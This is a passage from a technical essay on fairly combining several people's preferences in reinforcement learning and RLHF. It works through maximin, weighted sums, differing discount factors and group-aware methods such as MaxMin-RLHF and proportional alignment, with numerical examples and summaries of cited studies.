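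*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) shows why the totals matter. Suppose one principal has already collected 10 and the other nothing, and the system can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). Under a generalised Gini rule with a weight of 0.8 on the lower figure and 0.2 on the higher, (5, 5) wins by 5 to 2 if we count only future rewards. If we include past rewards, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), and adding (0, 10) wins by 10 to 7.

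### Maximin as a choice of weights

Although no fixed weights express ex-ante maximin, its best policy always maximises some weighted sum. Consider weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. A weighted average of the principals' returns is never below the lowest return, and it equals the lowest when all the weight is on the worst-off principal. Maximin therefore solves

$$\max_\pi \min_w \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi).$$

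The minimax theorem lets us swap the two operations:

$$\max_\pi \min_i J_i(\pi)=\min_w \max_\pi \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi).$$

In words, the best achievable minimum equals the smallest value, over all weightings, of the best weighted sum.

Half of this is immediate. For any weights, a policy's weighted sum is at least as high as its lowest return to any principal, so the best weighted sum is an upper limit on what maximin can achieve. For the other half, let $v$ be the best achievable minimum, so that no policy gives everyone more than $v$. If the system can randomise, a line like the one in the Polytope Lemma separates the achievable returns from the points where everyone has more than $v$. The slope of that line gives weights for which no policy's weighted sum exceeds $v$.

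On the night when Bob has the smaller job, policy X gives Ann the cluster, with returns of (4, 0), and policy Z gives it to Bob, with returns of (0, 2). As before, ex-ante maximin chooses X a third of the time and Z the rest, so each person's expected return is 4/3. The values in the table approach 4/3 from the other direction.

| Ann's weight | Bob's weight | X scores | Z scores | Best weighted sum |
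|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The smallest value in the last column is 4/3, at weights of 1/3 and 2/3. X, Z and every mixture of them tie at those weights, so a system trained on this reward has no reason to play X a third of the time. It could play X every time and leave Bob with nothing. Even a slight error in the weights would make it prefer either X or Z.

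Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and broke the tie with a small bonus for acting randomly. With this bonus, the system takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. With $\alpha=0.1$, the best weights for X and Z shift to about 0.322 and 0.678. X scores 1.287 and Z 1.356, which makes Z exactly twice as likely as X, as maximin requires. In other problems, the bonus can slightly worsen results because the system sometimes takes inferior actions.

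Skalse and Abate suggest that maximin may need a policy with memory, since the right choice could depend on what each principal has received so far. This is true when maximin is applied to realised totals or when the system cannot randomise. For expected returns, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that if an opponent picks the reward function from a closed, bounded, convex set, a policy that depends only on the current state can achieve the best guaranteed return. The weighted sums of the principals' rewards form such a set, so ex-ante maximin needs randomness but not memory.

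Siddique and colleagues extend the link to generalised Gini rules that put more weight on those who do worse. Such a rule's score is the lowest weighted sum we can get by assigning its fixed set of weights to the principals in any order. With weights of 2 and 1, for example, returns of (3, 1) give either 7 or 5, so the score is 5. The best policy under the rule therefore also maximises some weighted sum, again provided that the system can randomise.

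### Raising the weight of whoever does worst

Since designers don't know the right weights in advance, an algorithm can search for them:

1. Give every principal the same weight.
2. Train a policy on the weighted sum of their rewards.
3. Estimate each principal's return from that policy, and shift weight toward whoever did worst.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, keeping every policy.
5. To use the system, pick one of the saved policies at random and follow it throughout.

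Here are the first six rounds for X and Z. After each round, the algorithm multiplies each principal's weight by 0.9 raised to the power of their return, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

| Round | Weights (Ann, Bob) | Policy | Average return so far (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | X | 4, 0 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.60 | X | 4, 0 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.70 | Z | 2.67, 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.35, 0.65 | X | 3, 0.5 |
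| 5 | 0.26, 0.74 | Z | 2.4, 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.30, 0.70 | Z | 2, 1 |

From round 4 on, the pattern X, Z, Z repeats. After 300 rounds, Ann averages 1.35 and Bob averages 1.33, both close to the ideal 4/3.

Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, prove a guarantee for algorithms of this kind. It depends on two errors. One is $\varepsilon$, the most by which a trained policy falls short of the best weighted sum in any round. The other is the *regret* of the weights, which is how much higher the weighted returns were, added up over all $T$ rounds, than under the single weighting that would have made them lowest. For plain maximin, the guarantee is

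$$\min_i J_i(\text{mixture})\ \ge\ v-\varepsilon-\frac{\text{regret}}{T}.$$

The best weighted sum is never below $v$, so each round's policy scores at least $v-\varepsilon$, and so does the average over rounds. By the definition of regret, that average exceeds the mixture's lowest return by at most $\text{regret}/T$. With $n$ principals and returns between 0 and $M$, multiplying the weights as above with a well-chosen step size keeps $\text{regret}/T$ below $M\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$. For two principals and $M=4$, this bound is about 0.07 after 1,000 rounds.

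The weak point is $\varepsilon$, because nobody can check how far a large neural network is from the best policy for a given weighting. Standard methods can find a nearly optimal policy for each weighting only when the problem is small. Training hundreds of policies also takes a lot of compute.

The guarantee applies only to the mixture as a whole. The last policy in the 300-round run is Z, which gives Ann nothing, so designers can't just keep the final one. Picking a policy at random has the same drawback as the coin toss, because someone may lose badly in the run that actually happens. For cases where a single run matters, Eaton and colleagues suggest changing the algorithm to penalise each policy for its own shortfalls, so that a surplus under one policy cannot cancel a shortfall under another.

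In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) offer a way to avoid the draw when the same choice comes up every night. They consider systems that must reach a set total for each of several rewards, and give an example in which no weighted sum leads to the right policy. They instead make the weights part of the state and keep updating them while the system runs. An assistant that did this with the weights in the table would repeatedly give the cluster to Ann for one night and then to Bob for two.

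*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) had already treated the search as a game between a player who sets the weights and one who picks the policy. Eaton and colleagues' main advance is handling very many groups. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million combinations. Instead of going through them all, their method needs only a procedure for finding the worst-off group.

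A simpler version of the algorithm was tested on a small network in which an agent moves between nodes and earns rewards for the group that each node belongs to. An ordinary agent went to a node in the group with the highest reward and stayed there, earning up to 0.3 per step for that group alone. With a required floor of 0.04 per step for each of three groups, the algorithm met the floor within a few rounds. Raising the floor made the groups' rewards more equal but reduced the total. This version is easier to program, but it is only guaranteed to reach a solution eventually, and in the worst case it can be extremely slow.

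### Principals who discount the future differently

A weighted sum of rewards is a single reward function only if the principals share a discount factor. They often won't, since one person may care mostly about this week and another about next year. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example about work and play that also applies to Ann and Bob. Each night the cluster can run Ann's job, worth 0.5 to her, or Bob's, worth 0.3 to him. Ann's discount factor is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9.

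| Plan | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann every night | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Bob every night | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Ann tonight, then Bob | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Ann for two nights, then Bob | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The equal-weight sum selects the third plan. But tomorrow the assistant will face the same table and again give Ann one more night before switching to Bob. If it recalculates every night, Ann always gets the cluster and the total is 1.00, the lowest in the table. The weighted sum therefore violates update consistency, even though nobody has learned anything new or disagrees about the facts.

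Pitis proves that a reward depending only on the current state and action cannot express the combined objective for every combination of the principals' discount factors. The proof assumes that the principals and the objective all maximise expected utility and are update-consistent, that the objective is indifferent whenever all the principals are, and that every principal has some influence. Suppose Ann finds two plans equally good and Bob does not. The objective's preference between them comes entirely from Bob, so if we postpone both plans, that preference must shrink at Bob's rate. If instead Bob is indifferent and Ann is not, it must shrink at Ann's rate, so a single discount factor cannot work when their rates differ.

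The solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the assistant multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's own discount factor. After the first night, Ann's weight is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9. Giving Ann another night now scores $0.5\times0.5+0.9\times2.7=2.68$, and switching to Bob scores $0.9\times3=2.70$, so the assistant switches as planned. This requires storing only one extra number per principal.

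This can leave someone with almost no influence, as can the weights that shift when principals disagree about the facts. After ten nights Ann's weight is 0.3% of Bob's, even though she will care as much about that night's booking as she does about tonight's. Pitis therefore suggests blending the shrunken weights with the original ones after every step. If the blend is 95% shrunken and 5% original, Bob still gets every night after the first, but Ann's weight levels off at about 11% of his, so she could still win a night when she had an unusually important job. However, blending the weights means the assistant may sometimes depart from its original plan.

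In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) ask how to compute the plan with the highest total in such cases. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that pays each of them \$3 million a year. Renovating costs each \$1 million in the year they do it, and afterwards the hotel pays each \$6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

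| Years before renovating | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best plan is to wait two years. A system that cannot count the years can only renovate at once, never renovate, or decide at random each year. Renovating with probability 1/4 each year gives 13.67, which is better than either fixed choice but worse than waiting two years. A system that restarted its count every year would never renovate.

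Bahmani and colleagues show that a system needs no memory beyond a count of the steps taken. Impatient principals' stakes shrink faster over time, so the most patient principal's interests eventually outweigh everyone else's. The paper's algorithm first finds the policy that is best for the most patient principal, breaking ties in favor of the next most patient. After some step, no departure from that policy can raise the total, so the algorithm works backward from there and picks the best action for each earlier step.

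The running time grows manageably with the size of the problem unless two discount factors are very close. One small example, with factors of about 0.50251 and 0.50249, requires planning 120,324 steps ahead. Dropping the counter doesn't make the computation easier, because finding the best policy that ignores the date is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

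Weights only rescale the principals' rewards, so designers could use this algorithm for the training step in the search for maximin weights, but they would have to be careful about which figures they compared. Bob discounts the future more steeply than Alice, so his figure is lower under every plan for the hotel, even though they receive the same money. The maximin choice would therefore depend on Bob's reward function alone, and the hotel would never be renovated. Converting each figure to a yearly average removes Bob's disadvantage, since both then get 3 if they never renovate. Maximin would still rule out the renovation, because renovating at any time takes Bob's average below 3.

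## What happens when language models are trained on these rules

Most developers who train language models on people's preferences use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual form, RLHF fits one reward function to everyone's choices. This combines their preferences without calculating a weighted sum or a maximin score.

### How pooled training works

RLHF has three steps:

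1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it on good examples of the task. Call the result the starting model.
2. *Reward modelling.* The starting model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, which scores answers, so that differences in score predict these choices as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula.
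3. *Reinforcement learning.* Developers train the starting model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

If step 3 works perfectly, the probability of answer $y$ is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\kappa},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the starting model, $r(y)$ is its score and $\kappa$ is the size of the penalty. A smaller $\kappa$ lets the scores change the model more.

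The reward model doesn't account for who made each choice, and this can hide how strong people's preferences are. Suppose 70% of users prefer brief answers to full explanations by 1 unit on a common scale, the other 30% prefer full explanations by at least 1 unit, and everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Minority's preference for full explanations | Average utility, brief minus full | Comparisons that brief answers win | Fitted reward, brief minus full |
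|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

The fitted reward is higher for brief answers in every row, although full explanations have the higher average utility in the last two rows. A minority user who prefers full explanations by 3 units of utility picks them 95% of the time. A stronger preference can raise this by at most five percentage points, so it hardly affects the pooled data.

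Step 3 can then turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behavior. In the second row, if the starting model gives both kinds of answer equally often, a penalty of $\kappa=1$ leads to brief answers 53% of the time, and $\kappa=0.05$ leads to them 89% of the time.

Aouad and colleagues work out which users lose influence in the special case where each user's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and the differences between answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward is then proportional to a weighted average of the users' utilities, and each user's weight is the average variance of their choices. For someone who picks an answer with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for an undecided user and about 0.05 for one who picks the same answer 95% of the time, so users with firm preferences get less weight. Aouad and colleagues conclude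 that the most extreme users are ignored, but their formula implies that a user's influence levels off as their preferences get stronger.

Their remedy, the sign estimator, fits a reward function to match people's choices between pairs of answers as often as possible, ignoring how large the difference in reward is. It recovers the ranking by average utility if users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations with AI personas modelled on real users, where symmetry was not guaranteed, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help in the last two rows of the table, because the minority's strong preferences make the distribution lopsided and most comparisons still favor brief answers.

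### How much average utility is at stake

No method can get every such case right from one comparison per user. The comparisons in the last row would look the same if every user preferred brief answers by 0.05, but then brief answers would have the higher average utility.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. They assume every utility lies between 0 and 1, and people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with utility differences multiplied by a number $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ means people choose more consistently. A method's *distortion* is the largest ratio, across all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

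With one comparison per user, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This is 1.08 for $\beta=1$ and 2.53 for $\beta=5$. At $\beta=5$, people pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, yet for some populations a method may achieve only about 40% of the best average utility. The worst case gets worse as people choose more consistently, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they feel.

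RLHF can do worse than this limit. For large $\beta$, its distortion is at least about $\beta$, twice the minimum, even when the model may move any distance from the starting model. If the model must stay close, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. It may even be unbounded, depending on how developers choose which answers to compare.

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves the minimum in both settings. It looks for a lottery over answers that no other allowed lottery beats on average in direct comparisons. With only two answers and no requirement to stay close to the starting model, it always gives the one that wins more comparisons, so it also gives brief answers in all three rows of the table. Its guarantee limits how bad such mistakes can be.

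These are worst cases, so they do not show how much developers lose in practice. Distortion is also a ratio, so it depends on where zero utility is set. If the best average utility is 0.5 and a method achieves 0.2, the ratio is 2.5. Adding 1 to everyone's utility for every answer reduces the ratio to 1.25 without changing anyone's preferences.

### Who gains and who loses

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) looks at individuals instead of the average. It uses a dataset of more than 200,000 choices between language-model answers, made by people in five countries, to estimate how much each of 2,387 annotators cared about 15 features of an answer. It then calculates each annotator's welfare under several rules, where zero is the welfare from a model that picks between two answers at random.

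Some annotators fell below zero under pooled RLHF, so a coin toss would have served them better. Others fell below zero under the utilitarian sum, even though it used each person's estimated preferences. Some people therefore lose because their preferences conflict with those of people who together gain more, not because of pooling.

The researchers also tried maximising the sum while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. This protected the annotators who would otherwise have lost, but it reduced average welfare, and higher floors reduced it more. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people who would otherwise have fallen below the floor. If designers set the floor at the highest level everyone can reach, this rule becomes maximin with the sum as a tie-breaker.

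The comparison is useful because the estimated preferences stay the same while the rule changes. However, the estimates predicted only 74.5% of the choices held back for testing, so some apparent losers may just be people whose preferences the method measured badly. The researchers also calculated each rule's effects without training a language model on it.

They also prove that if utilities depend linearly on the features and the model meets the same mix of questions in training and in use, pooled RLHF gives everyone the same expected welfare as picking an annotator at random for each question and copying that person's choice. In the 52.6% row above, both methods would give brief answers 52.6% of the time. This holds only if the model is as inconsistent as the annotators. Training with a small $\kappa$ makes the model more consistent, so the result no longer applies.

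### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, introduced maximin as an objective for training language models. They start from what they call an impossibility result. Suppose a group supplies a share $\eta$ of the comparisons. Its *alignment gap* is how much better it would do, by its own reward function and after the penalty in step 3, with a model trained only for that group than with the pooled model. They prove that

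$$\text{alignment gap}\ \ge\ C\,\varepsilon\,(1-\eta),$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $C$ depends on the training set-up. When there are two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the same for both. If one supplies 80% of the data and the other 20%, the lower limit on the minority's gap is therefore four times the majority's.

This result does not favor maximin over a weighted sum. When groups want different answers to the same prompt, no single model can serve every group as well as separate models could, whichever rule it is trained on. The theorem shows that pooling the groups' preferences can serve a distinctive minority especially badly, but designers could respond by averaging separate rewards for each group as well as by using maximin.

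MaxMin-RLHF first has to sort people into groups. Designers choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each. The method assigns each person to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This requires records of which choices came from the same person.

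The method then estimates the average reward each group gets from the language model, takes one training step to raise the lowest, and repeats. This is a version of the alternating algorithm that puts all the weight on the group doing worst. It keeps only the final model, so the guarantee for a random mixture of saved policies does not apply. It also compares reward levels between groups, although people's choices do not determine the zero point of each group's reward scale.

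Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to continue film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews, and the other 20% wanted short ones. Training on one pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The two preferences hardly conflict, so this test does not show how much one group might have to give up for another.

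The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 simulated the users, who belonged to two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%, so the model did worse than guessing for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF sorted all the users into the correct groups after four rounds.

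The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favored the trained model's answers over those of the original Tulu2-7B. The researchers repeated the test with three pairs of groups.

| Win rate for each group (%) | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
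| Single reward, groups of 10 to 1 | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |

The researchers appear to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on equal groups, so the second row is the fair comparison. Compared with that row, the worst-served group gained 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 percentage points. The test used only 50 prompts, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

MaxMin-RLHF also had the higher average in every pair, but this improvement may come from estimating the two groups' preferences separately and not from maximin. The researchers compared maximin using separate rewards with a single pooled reward. They did not train a model on the average of the two groups' rewards, which is a weighted sum. With accurate rewards and perfect training, no model could have a higher average reward than that one.

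### When the minority supplies little data

Separate reward models also have a problem, because a small group's model has few comparisons to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) measured this by varying the minority's share of the data. They again used GPT-2 and film reviews, but the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to length. Each comparison was labelled with the group it came from.

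Their remedy is a reward model with a layer that all groups share, followed by a small separate part for each. The shared layer learns from everyone's comparisons, so the minority's reward model can draw on what the groups have in common. Under the assumptions of their analysis, the error in a group's estimated reward shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whereas with separate models it shrinks only as that group's own data grow.

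| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF: minority, majority | Shared layer: minority, majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590, 0.445 | 0.687, 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.628, 0.567 | 0.690, 0.670 |
| 10% | 0.647, 0.592 | 0.706, 0.767 |
| 20% | 0.673, 0.523 | 0.725, 0.750 |

The researchers also trained a model by maximin on the true rewards, and it scored 0.808 for the minority and 0.848 for the majority. Since the rule and the groups were the same, the difference between this model and the others comes mainly from errors in the estimated rewards. With 1% of the data, these errors lowered the minority's score by 0.218 under MaxMin-RLHF, and the shared layer recovered a little under half of that loss.

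The majority lost even more, and it had the lower score in every row for MaxMin-RLHF, although the method is supposed to raise the lowest score. The system may have misidentified which group was worse off and kept training for the wrong one. Poor data about a minority can therefore harm everyone under maximin, because that group's estimated reward may determine the whole training step.

The results were less consistent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations, but both also cared about correct answers. The table gives the minority's scores. The minority scored 0.415 with the true rewards.

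| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | Shared layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The shared layer helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less. Above that, separate reward models did better for the minority, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared layer blurred the differences between the groups. The scores under MaxMin-RLHF did not fall steadily as the minority shrank, since a 5% share gave a worse result than a 1% share.

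Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate how much data a system needs to identify the worst-off group. Their proof treats that group as the one whose ideal model would give the most varied answers, measured by entropy. This cannot be right in general, because adding 5 to one group's reward for every answer can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal model. The estimate therefore needs some further assumption about the zero point of each group's reward scale.

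### Proportional shares

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the model to give each group's favorite answer in rough proportion to the group's share of the population, rather than to maximize the average or the minimum. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers and 49% prefer the other, a model trained with RLHF without a penalty always gives the first, while a proportional model gives it 51% of the time.

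When there are more than two answers, pairwise comparisons give only an upper limit on how many people have each answer as their favorite. Anyone whose favorite is answer A will choose it over every alternative, so A's supporters cannot outnumber the people who choose it in the comparison where the fewest people choose it. Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability proportional to this limit.

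Suppose 45% of people rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, B, A.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose favorite it is | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Share of choices in its worst comparison | 45% | 55% | 20% |
| Probability under the proportional method | 37.5% | 45.8% | 16.7% |

B beats each of the others in direct comparisons, and both RLHF without a penalty and NLHF would always choose B. Under the proportional method, A's and C's supporters each get 83% of their proportional share. An exactly proportional model is impossible with this kind of data, because populations with different favorites can produce identical comparisons.

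The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred its choice to a random film 59.9% of the time, compared with 77.8% for RLHF. But every film got at least 49% of its proportional share, while RLHF gave some films with supporters no chance of being chosen. A setting in the method lets designers trade proportionality against how often people prefer its choice.

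The researchers also fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters. When simulated users compared ten colors, the proportional method beat the original model 61.6% of the time, while direct preference optimization, a standard method, beat it 85.7% of the time. Under the proportional method, the least well represented color got only 9% of its proportional share, but the standard method gave it almost nothing. On more realistic instructions, the two methods' win rates were within a percentage point of each other. When the groups differed over style, the least well represented group got 50% of its proportional share under the proportional method and 38% under the standard one. When they differed over expertise, the figures were 14% and 13%.

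This kind of proportionality depends only on people's favorites. That is enough in Moulin's fitness room, where each person likes one radio station and the Nash product also gives proportional shares. It works less well when nearly everyone would accept a compromise, or when one group's favorite answer would seriously harm another group.

Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that step 3 keeps the uncertainty in people's choices. RLHF then copies random annotators, which seems proportional because each of them gets an equal say. Kim and colleagues instead assume that RLHF always chooses the answer with the highest reward, so this result doesn't apply to their version of RLHF.

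### Giving groups different answers

A language model that knows something about its users can give different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends NLHF to this case. Training a separate model for each group is difficult when groups overlap, because $K$ groups can produce up to $2^K$ combinations of memberships. The paper's method instead keeps one lottery over answers for each group, blends the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user makes a single comparison.

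It compares each group with the best fixed lottery for that group, so it does not require judging whether one group is worse off than another. As data accumulate, every group's distortion falls to or below the limit that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. If a group's members all share a favorite answer that the model is allowed to give, its distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss. Halving a group's share of users still roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy.

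In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the method gave the worst-served group about 93% of what its best fixed choice would have given it, compared with 78% under NLHF (average distortions of 1.08 and 1.28). Much of this improvement comes from giving people different coffees, which Ann and Bob's assistant cannot do when only one of them can use the cluster. A second test used ratings that a language model generated for six answers to one question. Both tests involve only a few fixed options, so they do not show how the method would perform in training a large current model.

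### Separating the rule from the estimates and the groups

A group can be badly served because the rule sacrifices its interests, because the system misjudges its preferences, or because designers grouped it with people who have different preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues isolate the effect of the rule by holding the estimated preferences fixed. Mukherjee and colleagues isolate the effect of reward errors by comparing their results with a model trained on the true rewards. None of the experiments isolates the effect of grouping people differently. MaxMin-RLHF recovered its groups correctly, but the researchers had built them to be distinct and supplied the number of groups.

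Grouping matters a great deal under maximin. Suppose the 10% of users outside the majority are really two types of equal size.

| | Share of users | Brief answers | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 4 | 2 |
| First minority type | 5% | 1 | 6 |
| Second minority type | 5% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If designers treat the minority as one group, its average value is 1.25 for brief answers and 3.25 for full explanations. Maximin then selects full explanations, whose lowest value for any group is 2. If designers separate the minority's two types, the lowest value is 1 for brief answers and 0.5 for full explanations, so maximin selects brief answers. The average over all users favors brief answers, 3.725 to 2.125, under either grouping.

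None of these experiments tests dominance or update consistency, but MaxMin-RLHF should violate both because it is a form of ex-ante maximin. It averages each group's reward over all prompts, which correspond to states of the world, and then takes the lowest average.

Suppose half the prompts are about programming and half about history, and two groups want different styles of answer. As in the coin example, each group values an answer in its preferred style at 4, an answer in the other group's style at 0, and an answer in a mixed style at 1.5. Using the first group's style for programming and the second group's for history gives each group an average of 2. MaxMin-RLHF therefore ranks this policy above the mixed style, even though it would rank the mixed style higher if each subject were judged separately.

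The trained model would still follow the plan when a prompt arrived, because training has already fixed how it responds. But if developers later retrained it on programming questions alone, the first group's style would give the second group nothing. Training under the same rule would then replace that part of the plan with using each group's style half the time, which is worth 2 to each group.

Researchers could look for this reversal by training one model on all the prompts and a separate model on each subject, using the same groups and reward models. The clearest test would use groups that each care more about a different subject. Otherwise, a model could also give each group an average of 2 by using both styles equally often for every prompt, and retraining it on a single subject would not change its behavior.
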